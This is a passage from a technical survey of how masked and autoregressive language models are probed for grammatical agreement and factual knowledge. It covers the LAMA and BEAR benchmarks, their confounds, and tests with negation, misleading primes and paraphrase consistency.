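Removing information about grammatical number from the subject's vector did harm in the early layers but none from layer 9 on, when the blank's vector already contained that information. Removing it from the blank's vector instead did harm in the later layers and not the early ones. Deleting equally many random directions lowered the score by at most six points at layer 0 and at most one point at any other layer, so the harm did not come merely from deleting directions.

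By layer 7 a classifier can read the verb's number from the blank almost perfectly, yet removing that information there does not hurt BERT's predictions, presumably because later layers can recover it from other positions. BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing the directions learned from verbs did not hurt predictions when the researchers did it at the subject, nor did removing the directions learned from nouns at the blank. A classifier trained on both nouns and verbs reads number well from either, so its success would hide this difference.

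Lasri and colleagues then set attention weights to zero so that the blank could not attend to the subject across several layers, and the score fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by about 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the blank indirectly, through other words, and anyone who looked only at the blank's attention to *keys* would underestimate how much *keys* matters.

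These interventions show that BERT uses the subject's number, in a form that a linear classifier can find, and that the transfer of this information is complete by about layer 8. They don't show that BERT follows a general rule, because a habit tied to familiar phrases would also depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The sentences came from Wikipedia, where the habit and the rule mostly lead to the same verb form. Repeating the removal on nonsense sentences with a distractor, once at the subject and once at the distractor, would help show which noun BERT uses when it chooses the wrong form.

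### Predictions from the middle layers

A simpler way to follow a prediction through the network is to compute it before the final layer. BERT normally converts only the final layer's vector into word probabilities. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, applied the same conversion to every layer, again without training a classifier. They masked each of 55,590 tokens of English web reviews in turn and checked whether the top prediction was the original word, or at least had the same part of speech.

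They summarised the results with an expected layer, the average layer at which accuracy improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If accuracy rose by 10 points at layer 2 and 30 points at layer 6 and nowhere else, the expected layer would be $(2 \times 10 + 6 \times 30)/40 = 5$. The expected layer was 3.68 for the part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. For the blank in a review that said the agent's knowledge "made ____ feel secure", layer 3 ranked *to* and *a* above *him* and *me*. The original word, *us*, ranked first only from layer 11 onward.

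So BERT, on average, identifies the kind of word that belongs in the blank at an earlier layer than the exact word. But the expected layer for the exact word varied widely by word type. It was 3.11 for determiners such as *the* and 8.05 for proper names. Aoyama and Schneider caution that training optimises only the final layer for prediction, so a poor guess from layer 4 may mean that the information is missing, or only that it is not yet in a form the output step can use. Their method also changes nothing in the network, so it can't show that the final prediction depends on the information in earlier layers.

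The same limit applies to *Derivational Probing* (2025), which used linear probes to find the layers at which sentence structure forms in BERT. In sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the smaller BERT rated the grammatical version higher in 984 of 1,000 cases. The study links success and failure to the layer at which probes can detect the main verb's relations to the rest of the sentence. For this model, that comparison includes 16 failures. In one of them, "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so a noun of the opposite number can't have caused the error.

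### Agreement in newer models

Recent work applies both the test and the interventions to other kinds of model. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) refines the nonsense-word control by replacing only the subject with an invented noun, *wug* or *wugs*, followed by up to three distractors. Because the noun is invented, it has no familiar pairings with verbs.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports an intervention on Pythia-70M, a small autoregressive model. The intervention used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each internal vector as a short list of active features chosen from a much larger set. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb. Removing the "plural" features from the subject noun made it produce singular verbs instead,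 which is a more specific effect than a fall in accuracy. The matching "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. Some features that appeared on plural nouns, however, had no effect on the verb.

Masked diffusion models raise a problem that BERT's test avoids, because they often fill several blanks in one step. Ahmed, Chebbah and colleagues (2026), in *Domino*, hid both the subject and the verb in 2,502 pairs of sentences that differ only in the form of one of the two words. For each pair they computed

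$$A = \frac{p(\text{grammatical pair})}{p(\text{grammatical pair}) + p(\text{ungrammatical pair})}$$

where $p$ is the joint probability of the two hidden words. If the grammatical subject and verb together get 0.03 and the ungrammatical combination gets 0.02, $A$ is 0.6, and any value above 0.5 favours the grammatical version. A standard masked diffusion model favoured it in only 44 to 46 percent of pairs, depending on which of three text collections it was trained on. The low score is a consequence of the procedure. The model chooses the words of one step independently of each other, so it scores the verb without knowing whether the subject will be *dog* or *dogs*.

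When the researchers revealed the subject first and scored the verb in a second step, the share rose to between 66 and 74 percent. With the same weights, the network can therefore appear poor or moderately good at agreement, depending on the order in which it fills the blanks. Ahmed and colleagues recovered part of the difference by adding a small module that lets each word depend on the one chosen just before it in the same step.

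The model still scored near chance on pairs with another noun or a relative clause between subject and verb, even when the whole subject was visible. It has 170 million parameters, far fewer than LLaDA, so the result may not hold for large diffusion models. But it is at least as large as the BERT model that scored 97 percent on Wikipedia sentences with distracting nouns, so size alone can't explain the difference in their scores. The training text and test sentences also differed.

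## Factual tests: the LAMA benchmark and the cues that raise its scores

A factual test asks the model for a name or a noun from a vocabulary of thousands, whereas an agreement test offers it only two forms of one verb. Random guessing almost never succeeds on a factual test, so a correct answer looks like good evidence that the model has learned something about the world. The best-known factual test is LAMA (for "language model analysis"), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019).

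A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Building one from ordinary text takes a chain of programs, many of them trained on labelled examples, and errors accumulate from one program to the next. A language model learns from unlabelled text. If it also learned facts from that text, people could query it with a sentence that has a blank in place of the object.

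### From a database entry to a blank

For most of LAMA's relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template, a sentence pattern with slots for the subject and object. They filled in the subject and hid the object, as in "Dante was born in ____", and counted a fact as known if the model could predict the object.

The facts came from four sources. Google-RE supplied places and dates of birth and places of death. T-REx supplied 41 relations from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 facts for each relation. ConceptNet supplied common-sense facts ("Ravens can ____"). The researchers also rewrote 305 questions from the SQuAD reading test as statements with a blank.

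Every answer in LAMA had to be a single token, because producing a longer one requires a search procedure, and the score would then partly depend on its settings, such as how many candidates to keep and how to correct for length. The models all chose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, because a longer list makes it harder for the right answer to come first.

The measure was precision at 1 (top-1 accuracy), averaged over relations. The table shows it in percent for the larger BERT and for a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that relation in the test itself.

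| Source | Facts | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | – |

Petroni and colleagues were more interested in comparing BERT with a relation-extraction program. They gave the program the sentences that stated the facts, along with generous help in matching names, and it scored 33.8 percent on T-REx and 7.6 percent on Google-RE. Without such help, BERT did about as well on T-REx and better on Google-RE. The researchers suggested that language models trained on ever more text might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also regarded the language models' scores as a lower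 bound on the factual knowledge stored in a model, since a better template might bring out facts that theirs had missed.

BERT could not have scored 74.5 percent on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, by repeating a popular answer. On many-to-many relations, though, it beats the fixed answer by only 2.3 points. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which words tend to occur together. They found that accuracy rose with the number of times the training text mentioned the object, but not with mentions of the subject. It also rose with the similarity between the vectors for subject and object. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) reports a suggestion by Dufter and colleagues that fits this finding. They suggest that the model may simply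 choose a word of the right type whose vector is close to the subject's.

### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT often answered as if it were guessing from a person's name. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors.

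The effect was measured by deleting questions in two steps. The first filter removed any question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". These made up 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. The second filter tested whether BERT associated a person's name with the correct answer. For example, it removed the question about Jean Marais's native language if BERT ranked French among its first three answers to "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", or to the same sentence with *Marais*. This removed 58 percent of the native-language questions. Because the filter uses BERT's own associations, it targets the cues available to this particular model.

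On Google-RE and T-REx combined, the smaller BERT scored 29.2 percent on the full set, 22.3 percent after the first filter and 20.2 percent after both. The larger BERT scored 30.6, 24.6 and 23.0 percent on the same three sets.

BERT's score is unlikely to have fallen just because the filters removed famous people and products and left obscure ones. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector for that person or thing, learned from the text and links of Wikipedia, so the input no longer contained the name's spelling. This version scored 29.1 percent before filtering and 28.2 after. If the deleted questions had been easier in general, its score should have dropped more.

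The filtered score measures how often BERT is right when the name doesn't suggest the answer. The filter deletes every question where the name does suggest it, even though BERT may also have stored the fact, so the nine points that the smaller BERT lost don't measure the share of answers it had guessed.

### What the template predicts without a subject

Even with the helpful names deleted, LAMA's answers are unevenly distributed. Antarctica is the answer to 72 percent of its questions about which continent a place is on, because a random sample of Wikidata includes many small islands, as Wiland, Ploner and Akbik explain in *BEAR* (2024). A template that makes *Antarctica* likely for any subject would score very well on these questions.

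Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test with the same 41 relations, but made each answer within a relation correct equally often. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on the balanced test. The five most common correct answers for a relation cover an average of 48 percent of the questions in LAMA and 8 percent in the balanced test. BERT's predictions remained concentrated on a few answers. The five it gave most often made up 58 percent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 percent on the balanced test.

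Cao and colleagues then hid the subject too, leaving "____ was born in ____", and recorded the probabilities at the second blank, which can reflect only the template. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's predictions when the subjects were included. They call this guided guessing, in which the template sets the probabilities and the subject shifts them moderately.

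The subject influences BERT's answers more than that phrase suggests, since always giving the same answer would score at most about 1.7 percent on the balanced set, and BERT scored 16.5 percent. But balancing the answers did not remove names that hint at the answer, so some of that score may come from the sound or spelling of the subject. Some of the drop may also have occurred simply because the balanced set contains more answers that were rare in BERT's training data.

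Showing the model a solved example first, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", raises the score, but Cao and colleagues found that the example mainly helps BERT recognise what type of answer the blank needs. Among answers of that type, the correct one moved up or down in BERT's ranking more or less at random.

### Tuned prompts and a network that has learned nothing

Because a template can miss facts, several groups collected extra facts from Wikidata and searched for the wording, or prompt, that worked best on them. The resulting prompts aren't always readable. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that searches token by token, produced "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" as its prompt for the position a person held.

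Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which puts a few adjustable vectors between the subject and the blank, in place of the vectors for words like *was born in*. Training leaves BERT's weights unchanged and adjusts only these vectors to lower the usual masked-word loss on 800 training facts for each relation. On T-REx, the smaller BERT scored 31.1 percent with LAMA's templates and 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt.

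Training facts can help a program guess the answers on a test that contains none of those facts, so a high score doesn't establish that BERT knew far more than LAMA had shown. Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this with two simple statistical programs that contained no language model. One learned the most common answer for each relation from the training facts, so it would guess the same birthplace for John Donne as for everyone else. It got 17.3 percent of the test right. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers. It got 24.6 percent right overall and 62 percent on manufacturers, where it had learned, for example, that products with *Chevrolet* in their names are made by Chevrolet.

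So the training facts contain usable regularities. To test whether prompt tuning exploits them, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any correct answer had to come from the tuning. OptiPrompt still got some answers right, mostly by finding a prompt that made the network always give the most common answer, but in some cases by other means.

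AutoPrompt got nothing right in this control, but its prompts could still rely on regularities when used with the trained model, because a random network is hard to optimise and the control can miss them. With the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer over 95 percent of the time for six relations. The "consecrated" prompt produced *bishop* for every person in the test.

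Zhong and colleagues therefore split the test questions into easy and hard. They counted a question as easy if the naive Bayes classifier could answer it, or if a BERT trained on the same facts, starting from random weights or random word vectors, could. The other 23,493 of the 34,039 questions were hard. The table shows accuracy in percent on T-REx, including on the questions left after applying Poerner and colleagues' name filters.

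| Query | All | Helpful names removed | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 22.0 | 23.8 | – | – |
| LAMA's templates | 31.1 | 21.8 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 31.3 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 38.4 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

When BERT is tested with LAMA's own templates, and questions whose names hint at the answer are removed, it does slightly worse than a program that always gives the same answer for each relation. AutoPrompt scores 27 points higher than the templates on easy questions but only 2 points higher on hard ones, so most of its gain could have come from the training facts.

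### Facts that the fixed wording misses

OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard questions, which none of the three fitted models had answered correctly. For example, BERT completed LAMA's template "Francis Hagerup used to work in ____" with *London*, but gave the correct answer, *Oslo*, when prompted with OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues concede that some other program might predict even the hard facts from the training set. Still, the most plausible explanation is that BERT had information that LAMA's fixed wording didn't elicit, as Petroni and colleagues had suspected.

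A badly worded template can sharply lower a model's score. LAMA's template for citizenship is "Jens Evensen is ____ citizen", and the expected answer is *Norway*. English grammar calls for an adjective there, and BERT supplied *Danish*, an adjective for the wrong nationality. Cao and colleagues found that BERT-large scored zero on this relation with LAMA's template and 43.6 percent with "returned to ____".

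Neither figure fairly measures how much BERT has learned about citizenship. People can return to countries where they are not citizens. Cao and colleagues also found that the new wording, even without a subject, gave predictions much closer to LAMA's answer distribution. They found the same pattern with work locations, where "was born in" scored 40.3 percent and "used to work in" scored 11.0 percent. They concluded that better prompts are simply those that fit the test's answers better. The gain on hard questions suggests that this conclusion is too broad, at least for OptiPrompt.

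In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) add that a reworded prompt may work better because it resembles sentences in the training text. They recommend considering both the training text and the distribution of answers when judging a prompt. Poor wording lowers LAMA's score, while names and popular answers raise it, so the score is not a lower bound on knowledge. We can't tell from the total how far these errors cancel.

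### BEAR: choosing among whole sentences

Wiland and colleagues rebuilt the test to remove several of these faults. Their benchmark, BEAR, has 7,731 questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Within a relation, every answer is correct about equally often, so a model gains nothing by favouring one of them. Each question has only one correct answer, unlike some in LAMA. Wiland and colleagues note that LAMA accepts *Poland* but not *Denmark* after "Germany shares a border with ____". They also left out relations that change quickly, such as where someone lives, and preferred subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages to obscure ones such as Antarctic islands.

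BEAR also drops the single-token rule, which can exclude many questions. One version of BERT keeps *Togo* whole, while another splits it into *To* and *go*. RoBERTa, a later encoder model, splits 88 percent of the names of 194 countries. For its smaller version, the rule would exclude an average of 63 percent of the questions for a T-REx relation.

Instead of filling a blank, the model scores a complete sentence for each option. For the capital of Uganda it might score "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" at −6.2 and the same sentence with *Bandar Seri Begawan*, the capital of Brunei, at −7.1. The highest score counts as the model's answer. An autoregressive model provides such a score directly, as the sum of the log-probabilities of each token $x_t$ given the tokens before it:

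$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Masked language modelling does not define a probability for a whole sentence. BEAR uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar and colleagues described in 2020. The software hides one token, records the log-probability that the model gives to it, restores it and moves on to the next. The score is the sum

$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

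where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ hidden. A sentence of ten tokens takes ten runs of the model, and a question with 60 options takes about 600.

In this simple form the score favours names made of several tokens, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easier to predict. Suppose a model gives *To* a probability of 0.9 when *go* is visible, and *go* a probability of 0.8 when *To* is visible. *Togo* then contributes $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 = -0.33$ to the sum. A country with a one-token name and a probability of 0.2 contributes −1.61, so it ranks below *Togo* even if the model gives *Togo* as a whole a much lower probability.

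Kauf and Ivanova proposed a correction in 2023, which BEAR adopts. When the software hides a token, it also hides any later tokens of the same word. The model must now predict *To* without seeing *go*. If it gives *To* a probability of 0.05, *Togo* contributes $\log 0.05 + \log 0.8 = -3.22$, and the one-token country wins. (These probabilities are invented.)

The result is good enough for ranking options, but it is not the logarithm of a real probability. Each term is calculated with nearly all the other words known, including later ones, so the terms do not combine to give the probability of the sentence.

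Balancing the answers also doesn't stop a template from biasing a model's predictions. If the template makes a model favour *London* whatever the subject, that bias no longer raises the model's BEAR score, but it can still outweigh a fact that the model has stored about someone born in Leeds.

### What the score supports after the controls

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tests 29 models on BEAR, with five wordings for each relation. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

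| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 109 million | 18.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 149 million | 16.8 |
| GPT-2 | Autoregressive | 137 million | 12.8 |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 335 million | 19.3 |
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder | 335 million | 22.0 |
| OPT-350m | Autoregressive | 350 million | 19.0 |
| OPT-6.7b | Autoregressive | 6.7 billion | 42.8 |
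| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 8 billion | 62.2 |

LAMA could not have supported this comparison. At similar sizes, the encoder models score about as well as the autoregressive ones or better, so predicting masked words does not seem to be a worse way to learn facts. The high scores come from models many times larger, and the comparison includes no encoder above 561 million parameters. The smaller ModernBERT scores below the smaller BERT, although it was trained on far more text. One possible reason is that three quarters of BERT's training text was Wikipedia, and BEAR takes its facts from Wikipedia's companion database.

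It is less clear how far BERT's 18 percent is above chance. Fourteen of the relations have 60 options each. Kissling and colleagues give an average of 6.5 options for the others, which would put random guessing near 14 percent overall. Three of their models score below that, so the chance level is probably lower. They also found that the encoder models' confidence was less reliable than that of autoregressive models with similar accuracy.

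BEAR's filter is less effective against cues in people's names. It compares spelling, so it removes the Apple Watch from a question about manufacturers, but it does not remove a person whose name sounds Italian. How much such a name helps depends on the wrong options. A model can use it to pick Rome over Lagos, Lima and Oslo, but not over Milan, Naples and Turin.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested autoregressive models with 572 million parameters. They wrote 500 questions with five options each and used two sets of wrong answers. One set was drawn at random from the same relation, and the other contained close alternatives, such as cities in the region that a person's name suggests. A model trained on English scored 68.8 percent in English with the random options and 55.2 percent with the close ones. Both tests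 ask for the same facts, and guessing would score 20 percent on either, so the 13.6-point difference is a fair indication of how much loose associations can add to a multiple-choice score.

Even the lower figure is an average, so it doesn't show which answers came from stored facts. Newer ways of querying models have the same problem. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, asked GPT-4o and other models whether statements were true, but a model can also answer yes because of an association.

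Oji and colleagues changed what their models could learn. After they continued training the English model on Persian text, it answered 46.6 percent of the questions correctly in Persian with the close options. The score was 32.4 percent when they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned one of the subjects, and 47.2 percent when they instead deleted a similar amount of other text. About 14 points of the original score therefore depended on text about those subjects, which is much closer to evidence of learned facts than any score from a single finished model. The remaining 32.4 percent is harder to interpret, because the English model scored 26 percent on the Persian questions before it was trained on any Persian, and some of the rest may be knowledge carried over from English.

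## Negated and reworded sentences: whether the answer holds

If BERT fills in "Dante was born in ____" correctly because it has stored the fact, its answer should stay the same when the sentence is reworded and change when *not* is added. Several researchers have tested this by changing the words around the blank. Unlike a filter for helpful names, this test doesn't require guessing in advance which cue the model is using.

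### Sentences from experiments on people

*What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) takes its test sentences from psycholinguistics experiments. The original experimenters recorded which word people chose for a blank when they had plenty of time. They also recorded the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and varies with how expected the word is. Ettinger picked sentences on which the two measures disagree because the N400 does not reflect some of the information that people use when they have time. A model that relies on loose associations should also get these sentences wrong.

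Ettinger's first set has 34 short passages that call for common sense. In one, a man can't get a red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing "that ____" (*lipstick*). BERT-large's first guess matched the word people chose most often in 35 percent of the passages. This fell to 17 percent when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence. Many of the answers it still got right came from passages with a giveaway word, such as *touchdown* for *football*.

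The second set has 88 sentences that test whether a model tracks who did what to whom. *Served* fits "which customer the waitress had ____" much better than "which waitress the customer had ____". BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right order in 86 percent of cases, so it uses word order. But the difference in probability exceeded 0.01 in only 43 percent of cases, and *served* was its top prediction in both example sentences.

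Ettinger tested negation by comparing a true and a false ending, such as *bird* and *tree* after "A robin is a ____" and "A robin is not a ____". Of the 136 items, 72 are simple sentences about categories and 64 come from a later study that contrasted natural statements with less natural ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability.

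| Sentences | Without *not* | With *not* |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: "A robin is (not) a ____" | 100 | 0 |
| Natural: "quitting is (not) very ____" | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural: "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very ____" | 75 | 0 |

On the simple sentences, BERT gave *bird* the higher probability every time, with or without *not*. Its perfect score without *not* therefore doesn't show that its predictions depend on what is true, since an association between *robin* and *bird* would produce both results.

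BERT learned to predict what people write, but that does not explain why it completes "A robin is not a ___." with *bird* rather than *tree*, since people rarely write either sentence. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank, which ruled out a longer phrase such as *bird of prey*.

BERT did much better on the natural sentences, though each figure in the last two rows is based on only eight comparisons. In the 2019 preprint, Ettinger suggests that such statements are probably more common in the training text, and that this helps BERT more than their naturalness does.

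### Negated facts

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added *not* or a similar word to LAMA's factual questions. BERT-large's first guess stayed the same for 45 percent of the T-REx facts with many-to-one relations and 54 percent of those with many-to-many relations. It gave *fly* a probability of about 0.61 in "Birds can ____" and about 0.74 in "Birds cannot ____".

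Completing both a sentence and its negation with the same word is a contradiction, even when the negated sentence is true. For example, if BERT wrongly gives Paris as someone's birthplace, then "not born in Paris" is true, but the two answers still contradict each other. Kassner and Schütze also compared BERT's full rankings of possible answers. In most groups of questions, replacing the subject (Einstein with Newton, for example) changed the ranking more than adding *not* did. Negation often has little effect on BERT's answers, even though the subject evidently affects them.

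An experiment by Kassner and Schütze suggests that BERT's trouble with negation is not explained entirely by the rarity of negated sentences in its training text, which they suspect is a cause. They trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 subjects. For 30 percent of the subjects they held back one kind, so the training text might include "X is good" but not "X is not bad". The model filled in about 90 percent of the blanks correctly in sentences it had seen, but only about 20 percent in those held back. After further training to label sentences true or false, it got all of them right. The network could represent the distinction, but predicting masked words had not trained it to apply the distinction to new sentences.

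Recent tests of generative models give mixed results. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports how well four open models detect false or unsupported claims before and after the text is negated. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 74 to 51 percent. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues turned small logic programs into English and specified which of four interpretations of negation to apply. The best open model scored between 59 and 74 percent, depending on the interpretation, while two frontier models scored 100 percent on the main test.

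These tasks involve reasoning over a given text, so they don't update BERT's results on single blanks, but they do show that not all language models fail on negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to the earlier tests and pairs questions from six sources with negated versions. The questions are selected so that a second correct answer to the original question can't be counted as a correct answer to the negated one.

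### A misleading word before the sentence

Kassner and Schütze also placed a wrong answer and a question mark before the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". BERT-large then filled in *talk*. They call the added word a misprime, after priming in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly without a misprime. The table shows the percentage of these that it got wrong once the misprime was added, for 7,034 many-to-one facts and 386 birthplaces.

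| Before "Munich is located in ____" | Many-to-one facts | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The answer to another question of the same kind ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | 41.2 | 98.4 |

Some of BERT's correct answers were more robust than others. When the prompt included a plausible wrong answer, BERT lost almost all of its correct birthplaces but only 30 percent of its correct answers for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. LAMA gives a correct answer the same credit regardless of how easily BERT can be led to change it.

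Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT mostly matches the current text to similar text, and may not have learned facts at all. The second claim goes further than the results support. In ordinary writing, a word that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again, so repeating it is a reasonable prediction. The correct answer also often stayed near the top of BERT's ranking. With "Kiev?" in front of a sentence about a man born in Moscow, BERT ranked *Kiev* first and *Moscow* second, so the association with Moscow was still there, but the nearby word had a stronger effect.

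### Consistency across paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021) built ParaRel for the opposite test, in which the answer should stay the same when the sentence is reworded. Its 328 sentence patterns cover 38 of LAMA's relations. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on ____" and "Seinfeld premiered on ____" express the same relation. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, and let the model choose only among the possible answers for each relation.

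Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, whether or not the answer is correct. For a relation with $n$ wordings and a set $D$ of subjects, let $\hat{y}_k(d)$ be the model's answer about subject $d$ with wording $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k(d) = \hat{y}_l(d)]$$

Accuracy uses only LAMA's original wording, so it can be high while consistency is low. Here are invented answers about five people's birthplaces:

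| Correct answer | Original wording | Second wording | Third wording | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | 3 of 3 |
| Oslo | Oslo | Bergen | Lima | 0 of 3 |
| Lyon | Lyon | Paris | Lyon | 1 of 3 |
| Leeds | Leeds | London | York | 0 of 3 |
| Kraków | Warsaw | Warsaw | Berlin | 1 of 3 |

The model gets four of five right with the original wording, so its accuracy is 80 percent. Only 5 of the 15 pairs of answers agree, so its consistency is 33 percent. It answers correctly with all three wordings for one of the five people, or 20 percent. If the tester had started from the second wording, the model's accuracy would have been 20 percent.

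The actual results, in percent and averaged over relations, were less extreme:

| Model | Correct with LAMA's wording | Consistency | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| Most common answer every time | 23.1 | 100 | 23.1 |

BERT-large was correct with at least one wording for 65.7 percent of the facts. Its score on the same facts therefore ranges from 30 to 66 percent, depending on how strictly one counts. The upper figure surely includes some lucky guesses, since each relation has almost nine wordings on average. Consistency also varied by relation, from 92 percent for capitals to 44 percent for owners.

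Some paraphrases differ slightly in meaning. Being "native to" a place is not quite the same as being born there, and BERT answered Amsterdam for one man with one wording and Madagascar with the other. But BERT-large's consistency was only 67.5 percent when the wordings differed just in sentence structure, so small differences in meaning can't account for most of the inconsistency. The model also named *Nissan* as the company that produced the Nissan Livina Geniss but *Renault* as the one that created it, even though the maker's name is part of the car's name.

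*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual encoders were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in other languages.

### Predictions that no single distribution can produce

A masked language model's predictions can also conflict within one sentence, without any rewording. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why by counting. Imagine a language with two words, *yes* and *no*, in which every sentence has two words. It has four possible sentences, and their probabilities must add up to one, so three numbers fix them all. An autoregressive model supplies exactly three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model predicts either word from the other, which takes four numbers. Nothing in its training forces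 the four to agree. In general, for a vocabulary of $V$ words and sentences of length $L$, a masked model makes

$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

free predictions about single blanks, while $V^L - 1$ numbers fix the probabilities of all the sentences.

Suppose a sentence about pets can begin with *brown* or *white*, followed by *cats* or *dogs*. If a model assigns *cats* twice the probability of *dogs* after *brown*, and *brown* three times the probability of *white* before *dogs*, then *brown cats* must be six times as probable as *white dogs*. But if it also assigns *brown* half the probability of *white* before *cats*, and equal probabilities to *cats* and *dogs* after *white*, then *brown cats* must be half as probable as *white dogs*. These predictions conflict because no set of probabilities for the four phrases can satisfy both ratios.

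Young and colleagues collected 7,431 such groups of phrases and calculated each of the eight probabilities in a group from the other seven. For RoBERTa-large, the calculated value typically differed from the model's own by a factor of about 2.2. They admit that they chose the phrases in a somewhat unprincipled way, so the exact factor may not carry over to other text.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, found the same incompatibility in BERT by another method. They also computed, for pairs of hidden words, the single joint distribution closest to BERT's predictions. This distribution predicted one word from the other slightly better than BERT did on image captions and slightly worse on news summaries. Some of the inconsistency is therefore prediction error that a coherent model could avoid.

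A masked probability may not qualify as a degree of belief, because on the usual theory a person's degrees of belief fit together by the rules of probability. When BERT gives *Oslo* a probability of 0.6 after a person's name, that number applies only to that blank with those visible words. If the name is hidden and *Oslo* is shown, BERT may give the name a probability that cannot belong to the same joint distribution as the first. The probability is still useful for comparing words at the same blank, as in the agreement tests. Autoregressive models avoid this conflict by construction, but they can still answer two paraphrases differently, which Young and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

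### Whether the confidence is right

A less demanding requirement is calibration, meaning that answers given with 0.8 confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. Kissling and colleagues measured it on BEAR, the multiple-choice successor to LAMA. They turned the options' scores into probabilities and took the highest as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

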